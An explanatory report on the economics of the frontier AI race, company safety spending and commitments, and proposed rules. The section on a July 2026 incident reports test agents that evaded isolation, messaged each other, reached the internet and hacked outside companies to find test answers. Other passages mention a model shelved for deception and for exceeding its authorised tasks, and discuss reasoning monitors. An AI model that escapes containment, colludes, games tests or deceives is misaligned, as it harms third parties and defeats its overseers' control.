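The Texas A&M economist Li Gan quantifies a similar problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each put 5% of their compute into safety research. They choose how much goes to capability research and use the rest to serve customers.

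Compute doubles every six months however fast a lab moves, so a lab that slows down has more chips when it reaches each later stage. Cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of compute therefore lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to about 22.

Both using capable systems and training stronger ones create danger. Safety research builds up knowledge *S*, which multiplies every later hazard by e^(−*S*). A year of safety research adds 1.03 to *S*, so it multiplies later hazard by about 0.36. A slower takeoff gives this knowledge more time to build up, but it also adds months spent with dangerous systems. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a rule common to all the labs would not slow them.

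A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. For a racing lab, the required cut in cumulative hazard is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*.

Suppose three labs are competing (*N* = 3), the monthly discount rate *r* is 0.25%, and half of the industry's value goes to the winner (*π* = 0.5). Suppose also that a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market by roughly 7.5% (*κ*). A racing lab would then wait a month only if waiting cut the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that slows every lab equally, a cut of 0.25 points is enough to justify the wait, because the delay doesn't change who wins and the calculation includes the whole industry's hazard.

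| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Best common rule for the labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
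| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Although the common rule here maximises the labs' own expected value rather than society's, it almost stops capability research. It is easier to imagine a government adopting the version that limits the delay to 12 months, but that version leaves a risk of nearly one in two.

### How much of this is assumed?

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan then sets *κ* so that racing labs choose to spend 50% on capability research. The calculation therefore shows what a common rule would change if labs raced this fast, but it can't show whether real labs would.

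In the same example, the productivity of safety research is also chosen to match a judgement that a strict safety regime would lower the risk to about 40%. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), treats this productivity as the main unknown in proposals to limit risk or delay.

Gan repeats the analysis with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%. Because there is less risk to remove, a racing lab would delay by a month for a reduction of only 1.7 percentage points, but this is still about seven times what the common rule requires.

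The calibration fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, because no value of *κ* then leads the labs to choose 50%. If *κ* keeps its original value, they put 95% of their compute into capability research. This is a serious gap, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff run from 9 to 18 months.

The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because the labs would then choose more than 50% even with no prize for arriving first. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff at full speed. Someone who accepts a figure in that range can still think labs would race, but can't use this calibration to estimate how much competition between them contributes.

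### More safety research without a speed limit

Suppose every lab has to raise its spending on safety research but remains free to choose its speed.

| Compute for safety research | Racing labs' compute for capability research | Risk with racing | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research helps, but the labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. The same happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but racing labs speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. This supports Trager's worry that developers may use better safety methods to increase performance.

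Real labs probably couldn't speed up as much as the labs in the model, though. The model's labs spend 25% of their compute on safety and 75% on capability research, which leaves none for serving customers. They can do this because the model leaves out income from customers, which real labs need.

The AI Futures Project suggests combining a 25% minimum for safety research with a 70% minimum for customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research, which would also limit speed.

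The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on voluntary controls and audits. In Gan's model, audits without a speed limit can lower risk by getting labs to do more or better safety work, but they don't reduce what each lab gains from going faster. The model doesn't include the audits themselves, so it can't be used to judge whether they would catch a dangerous system before release.

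### One careful lab, or shared discoveries

One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of the three labs cuts capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is only 27% of the reduction under the common rule. If one lab cuts to 10% instead, the risk is 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

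When one lab slows down, its rivals may slow down too or speed up. For small changes in speed, their response depends on how large the winner's prize is compared with what every survivor gets. With three labs, rivals speed up if the prize is less than three times what every survivor gets, because the careful lab has made it easier for them to win.

In the model, if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would move every lab forward and increase the danger to everyone, so each lab would prefer the same pace as under the common rule.

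Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, labs would release findings late, giving the lab that made the discovery a head start, and would keep some research private. Foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, would also read the published findings. A lab that published everything while others published nothing would probably just help them catch up.

### A race that both sides expect to lose

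*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which David Tan first released in December 2025, models the last decision in a race, when either of two players can deploy AGI. In an invented example, a player loses 10 by deploying. A safe success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other player. There is a 50% chance of a catastrophe, in which each player would lose 150.

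The player who deploys first can expect to lose 35 (half of 100, minus half of 150, minus 10), while the other can expect to lose 75. Each player therefore tries to deploy first, even though both can expect to lose.

A worse catastrophe wouldn't deter them. If each player stood to lose 1,500 in a catastrophe, going first would mean an expected loss of 710 and coming second an expected loss of 750. The difference is still 40, because the catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it. If each stood to lose 150, each would want to deploy first once the prize was worth more than 20, but could expect a gain only if it was worth more than 170. Tan calls the range between 20 and 170 the "suicide region". Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also race at an expected loss, but only once there are enough of them, whereas two players are enough in Tan's model.

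A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system has a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe, its expected loss from coming second is 90 instead of 75. The advantage of going first then rises from 40 to 55, and this increase grows with the size of the catastrophe. The developers most worried about AI could therefore be the most eager to deploy first.

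For the same reason, Tan expects that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. The dangerous range in the example would disappear if the loser received about 47% of the prize, or if the first player were liable for an extra 300, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan accepts that no company could put up enough collateral for an existential disaster, but thinks the liability rule could work for smaller ones.

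In this model, verification can make a player either more careful or less careful. A player who knows its rival is years from deployment can take its time, but one who sees that the rival is almost ready may rush out an unsafe system.

Whether a worse catastrophe deters developers depends largely on whether one developer's restraint can influence another's. Tan assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys under the same conditions. But safety also improves with time in the model, so the players would gain if both could wait. If two more years of safety research raised the chance of success from 50% to 73%, the first player's expected loss of 35 would become a gain of 22.5. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can see each other slow down and respond, so greater danger makes them more willing to wait.

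### Which models can say anything about early investment?

None of these models lets competing developers choose whether to pay for safety research years before they need it. The closest, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), has a single lab and no competitors. A regulator decides when the lab should move compute from customers to safety. The regulator also limits how much service customers can lose and how late the lab can be, with the deadline standing in for a rival.

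| Model | How safety improves | What it can show about early work |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 | It doesn't | Nothing directly |
| Tan's preemption model | With time, at a fixed rate | Only what both players lose by not waiting |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 | With time, at a fixed rate | How a better starting point affects willingness to wait |
| Gan's race between labs | With research, at a spending level fixed in advance | What more knowledge or spending would change |
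| Gan's single lab | With research, on a schedule the regulator chooses | When to spend during the takeoff |

In the single-lab model, the best plan usually puts more resources into safety near the start, relative to what customers get, because knowledge gained early reduces the hazard at every later stage. Customers also lose less when the models are weaker and there is less compute. If customers give up services worth about two months of the takeoff, this plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

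"Early" here means the first months of an 18-month takeoff. The advantage also disappears if safety research becomes productive fast enough as models improve, as Bostrom expects once AGI exists. Gan further assumes that progress depends on the share of compute used for safety, not the amount, so the doubling of compute every six months does not speed up later safety research. Someone who disagrees with these assumptions has little reason to accept the schedule.

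The race model gives a rough estimate of the value of safety work done before the takeoff. If the labs began with an extra year's worth of safety knowledge, all later hazards would be 0.36 times as large, and the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to about 39%. But the labs would also have less reason to be careful, and by the model's formulas they would speed up to the maximum, raising the risk to about 45%. The overall reduction would still be larger than racing labs achieve by spending 25% of their compute on safety throughout the takeoff. This estimate assumes that research on earlier systems remains useful for later ones, which is probably true of work on data-centre security.

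Under the same fitted numbers, a late increase in safety research would reduce the hazard only slowly. When 5% of compute goes to safety research, new knowledge halves the hazard about every eight months. When all of it does, halving still takes 2.9 months, according to Gan. A lab that discovered during the takeoff that its hazard was four times too high would therefore need almost six months to fix it, even if it stopped serving customers and training new models.

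## What have AI companies done with safety work under competitive pressure?

AI companies publish so little about their safety spending that outsiders can't tell whether the share of their spending that goes to safety is rising or falling, but their promises are easier to track. Between 2023 and early 2026, OpenAI reportedly fell far short of one large commitment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made other commitments conditional on what their rivals do. Later in 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and shelved a new model, although competition had not eased.

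### How much do they spend on safety?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that safety work used about 6% of the company's compute for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI used about 12%.

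The figure covers one week at one company, and the total excludes the chips that serve customers. Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A researcher who spends a month reading what agents did may use very few chips, so the share of compute probably understates the effort spent on safety.

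Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If all of that had gone to research and development, 6% would be just under $600 million. The actual figure for safety compute must be lower because customers use much of the capacity, but salaries would be an additional expense.

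In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If a quarter of the company's compute went to monitored work, monitoring would add about 5% to the total. The estimate covers only running the safeguard and excludes the research behind it.

| Figure | Who and when | Share of what | What it pays for |
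|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | OpenAI, promised in July 2023 | Compute secured by that date | One research team, over four years |
| 6% | Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | Compute for AI research and development | Safety work |
| 20% | OpenAI, August 2026 | Inference compute under monitoring | Running the monitors |

OpenAI's two long posts on safety in August 2026 don't give totals for the chips, staff or money it devotes to safety research, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't seem to have published the share of their resources that goes to it. The evidence on staff numbers is mostly anecdotal. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said in 2024 that the company's AGI safety group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16.

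Even a full set of figures would be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could report a much larger safety share by counting that work as safety. Anthropic described its methods so that other labs could use them, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). It chose compute partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to verify. Gan assumed in a race model that labs put 5% of all their compute into safety research, which may be too high if Anthropic's week in July was typical.

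### The 20% that OpenAI promised

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Both leaders left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

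Later that month, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20%. Kahn's sources, about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, also said the company had never made clear how to calculate the 20%.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because "to date" fixed the amount of compute while the company kept growing. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year (You). At that rate, a fifth of its compute in July 2023 would be less than 1% of its compute three years later.

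Competition is a plausible reason for the refusals, since any chip the team used could not be used to serve customers or train the next product. But office politics may have mattered too. Sutskever had voted in November 2023 to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Altman returned within days.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards each one requires. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

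There is some logic to this, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help adds less danger than the first. But every company can reason this way, and the requirement to stay safer than the rival is weak when the rival is careless. If safety were scored out of 100, a company at 80 could drop to 45 after a rival released a system at 40.

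Anthropic had adopted a similar exception six months earlier. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company would pause training if it could not meet the safety standards for more powerful models. A footnote to the October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer was passing a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

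In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The standard no longer covered employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The timing suggests that the old wording would have been hard to meet, though Anthropic may also have realized that the rule was badly written only when it had to apply it.

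The larger change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. The old policy had what Semafor calls a binary trigger, and the new one allows more flexible responses. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by PC Gamer that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argues in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

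Anthropic still intends to hold back dangerous AI in some circumstances, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". That wording comes from an Axios report quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Anthropic's caution therefore depends on its lead, as in the 2013 race model. If its lead were only a month, Anthropic could go ahead with a Claude model that it would delay if it led by a year.

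Anthropic also gave a reason that had less to do with rivals, saying the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

### Shorter tests

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People who had done the testing blamed competitive pressure.

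OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, and an automated test can cover in an hour what once took a team a week. But automation doesn't help much with problems nobody has thought to test for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

### The July 2026 incident

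In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work separately found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at outside companies, mainly to look for answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* names two of the companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

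OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not realise how much communication was going on. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack.

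OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it ran them on many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. Since OpenAI already had monitors, years of earlier research would have helped here only if it had also applied the results more widely. A 20% running cost gives any company a reason to monitor selectively, although OpenAI says only that it had focused on the work it considered riskiest.

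The incident changed how OpenAI trains and tests its models. By late August it required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold at the end of August.

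This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). It is unclear how far the incident caused the pause. Altman said it had forced the pause, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and also cited the abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released.

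OpenAI also changed its public position. Altman said the company might have to pace AI development and had helped word a petition asking the US government to support an international way of slowing AI. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work with other labs on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

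Outsiders still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York would not have required a report of the July incident. Other developers had similar incidents. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, says Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. Amodei acknowledges less severe incidents at Anthropic.

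### Slowing down anyway

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, at that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, a significant number of the jobs involving Astra were still on hold.

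OpenAI's slowdown is the best example of a company keeping an expensive promise it had made in advance. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, and its account of the slowdown does not mention the 2025 exception for careless rivals. Anthropic, its main competitor, did not join in. Anthropic saw no need to pause, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

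In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers had only a short wait. OpenAI said in a post that month, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

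OpenAI's decision to shelve a model while competing with other companies is evidence that safety test results can lead a company to call off a launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A model that customers loved and that mostly endangered other people would be a harder test of a company's willingness to put safety first.

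### Does good practice spread?

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers sometimes have a similar effect. He admits that the strategy involves a tension, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

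He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so nobody can check these cases. The best public candidate for such a practice is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

Governments were also asking companies for frameworks like Anthropic's. OpenAI (2023) described its framework that October in an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit that also covered commitments it had made in July. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to have one ready by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs around that deadline, about 17 months after Anthropic's. Anthropic probably influenced the content of the frameworks, but the dates suggest that government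 pressure did more than Anthropic's example to make the slower companies write one.

Anthropic's September 2026 commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company has the same problem. The White House accord of the same month advocates similar steps.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the hiring mechanism but worries that it can mislead rivals about what matters to recruits, because someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values. His larger objection is that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. If so, getting everyone to copy them does little to make up for making everyone hurry. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks this works less well.

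### What employees told Axios

In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported industry insiders saying that the AI race might be impossible to reconcile with safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

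Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The following week, Amodei wrote about a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

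The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. But neither company, in its quoted reply, disputed that the models are hard to control.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The July incident supports this, since the agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Keeping models internal would also remove customers' pressure on a company to prevent accidents.

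### How much of this did competition cause?

Competition's role is clearest in Anthropic's February 2026 decision, because the company named its rivals as a reason and made its caution depend on its lead over them. This evidence is not conclusive, though, because a company that weakens a promise looks better if it can blame its competitors, and Anthropic was also calling for rules that would bind them.

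The other cases have more alternative explanations. Kahn's sources said that requests for chips were refused, which could have resulted from commercial pressure, a dispute among OpenAI's leaders, or both. Testers blamed competition for the shorter tests, while OpenAI credited automation. The July incident involved poor communication and incomplete monitoring, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that haste caused either.

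Technical difficulty explains part of the companies' record on safety work. Mills reports that researchers do not yet have a technical solution for controlling the most advanced models, and a bigger budget might not produce one quickly. But this doesn't explain why a company would train a stronger model before it can control the last one. It may do so because of what it expects to lose by waiting. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October share-sale filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to rivals unless it develops AI that can improve itself.

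Amodei also became more worried about risk during the summer of 2026, and OpenAI says it did too. Both then called for a slower pace while still competing for customers and investors. More danger can therefore make a company more careful even when its rivals are as close as before, so it is hard to infer the strength of competition from a company's behavior.

The companies have only partly repeated the copying of risky choices seen in the race experiments. OpenAI fit the pattern in 2025, when it followed Anthropic by six months in adopting an exception that applies when rivals are careless. The events of 2026 don't fit, because in February Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, and in August OpenAI kept its own.

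## Who could pay for early work, and which rules would change the incentives?

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down by itself. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "develop the technical and governance tools" that a later slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

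The letter had 1,224 signatures within about a day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, but xAI was absent. In an early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the rest of the staff think.

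Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI said AI development might one day speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and said the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Experts told Fortune that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds them all to the same rules at the same time (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He compared it to bridge engineers who promise better commutes while experts disagree about whether the bridge will collapse.

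### What IFP wants governments and donors to fund

The letter names no budget and no agency. IFP's report of August 2026 does, in 23 recommendations. Because nobody knows how dangerous automated AI research will be, IFP limits itself to measures that meet five criteria:

- They target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
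- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- They don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

A ban on new data centres fails the second criterion, because it would also stop hospitals and software companies from using more of the AI that already exists. Verification research meets the third criterion less obviously, because its main use is in an agreement that may never be reached. IFP answers that companies could use the same tools for smaller deals. For example, they could prove to each other that none of them trains models on research into making viruses more dangerous.

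| Proposal | Who would pay | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verification Consortium | Government, industry and donors | A list of what to verify and by when, plus grants |
| Hardware testbeds | AI and cloud companies, by lending or giving equipment | Chips that researchers can tamper with and break |
| Prizes | Mainly donors | Solutions to well-defined problems |
| Pilot data centre | Industry and non-profit partners | A working design with a known cost |
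| DARPA and National Science Foundation programmes | Government | Complete prototypes and the science behind them |
| Larger budget for CAISI | Government | Staff who can test models and advise officials |

Prizes suit problems where success is easy to judge, such as telling from power readings whether chips are training a model. The donor pays only if somebody succeeds. But entrants would have to find their own hardware, which would keep out many small teams. So IFP also proposes a larger contest in which each team gets a budget and a small cluster of chips. The teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their chips, and could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated.

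IFP cites Project Vela as a precedent for the DARPA programme, describing it as a project to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 test-ban treaty. Vela began almost four years before the treaty, which makes it an even better precedent than IFP's description suggests.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would get at least $84 million a year and 184 staff. Josh You's estimates imply that Anthropic alone spent more than $84 million on compute and infrastructure on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. CAISI could spend part of its money on computing time for the companies' own alignment teams. This funding might have helped OpenAI's superalignment team, whose requests for chips the company reportedly refused. It might also have let OpenAI cut what it gave the team by the same amount, so CAISI would need to know what a company was already spending.

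### What has anyone paid for since?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have announced the consortium, the prizes or the pilot data centre. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme pays for research on interpretability, control and robustness, which helps developers check their own models more than it helps them check their rivals'. The philanthropic grants for verification hardware that RAND listed, at most about $14 million, predate IFP's report.

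The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomes in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline would be cheap and need no new technology, but each side would still have to trust the other's account of what happened.

Companies have spent more, mostly on their own systems. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Spending mostly on their own systems is roughly what public goods theory predicts, since Anthropic gets most of the benefit of fixing its own computers but only a small part of the benefit of a device that lets any country check any other.

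The timing also depends on who pays. If the new Congress that meets in January 2027 funded a three-year verification project that autumn, the tool would be ready in late 2030, two years after the date leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic give for fully automated AI research. Donors could start sooner. IFP says philanthropists could set up the consortium without the government, but it thinks official involvement will probably be needed to get rival companies to work together closely and to establish what an international agreement would have to verify.

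### Laws that mostly reveal information

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from the news site The Paypers.

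By You's figures, $1 million pays for about 15 minutes of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure. A fine of that size won't change how fast a leading company moves, although bad publicity might. Neither law sets a minimum budget for safety research. Publishing a framework mainly helps outsiders learn more. It also takes some staff time, and a company may find it harder to cut safeguards it has described in public.

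Companies still disclose little about automated AI research. According to IFP, they face almost no duty to disclose how they divide their compute or how much of their research AI systems do. IFP would keep disclosure of most of those figures voluntary but have Congress require disclosure about incidents and risk management. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

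Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so auditors know when they will have paying customers and have a reason to develop their methods now. The law also gives investors more notice than most other measures do.

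The lawyers Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* that Congress should set the rules instead of the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Any bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes a veto threat will lead to light regulation that doesn't sacrifice innovation.

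Anthropic's position on whether federal law should replace state AI rules has shifted. In June, Anthropic accepted in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a federal law could replace state rules on the safety functions the law covered. By November, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), Amodei wanted a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

### The White House Accord

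On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use.
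2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law, but it creates no legal requirements, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

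Companies that write their own standards may not make them demanding. A company can choose standards it already meets, hire an auditor it expects to be lenient, and decide how to define "independent". The four layers could still catch a failure caused by poor communication, such as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack. They are weaker when executives hear a warning and ignore it. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the auditors might have helped in that case.

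Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start". Gan's race model shows that even with honest audits, each company would gain as much as before from moving faster.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in that order. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and called on governments to require it of other companies.

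The evaluators would report incidents, check that a company follows its own safety practices, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. However, bank supervisors have legal powers and can return even if the bank objects, while an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them.

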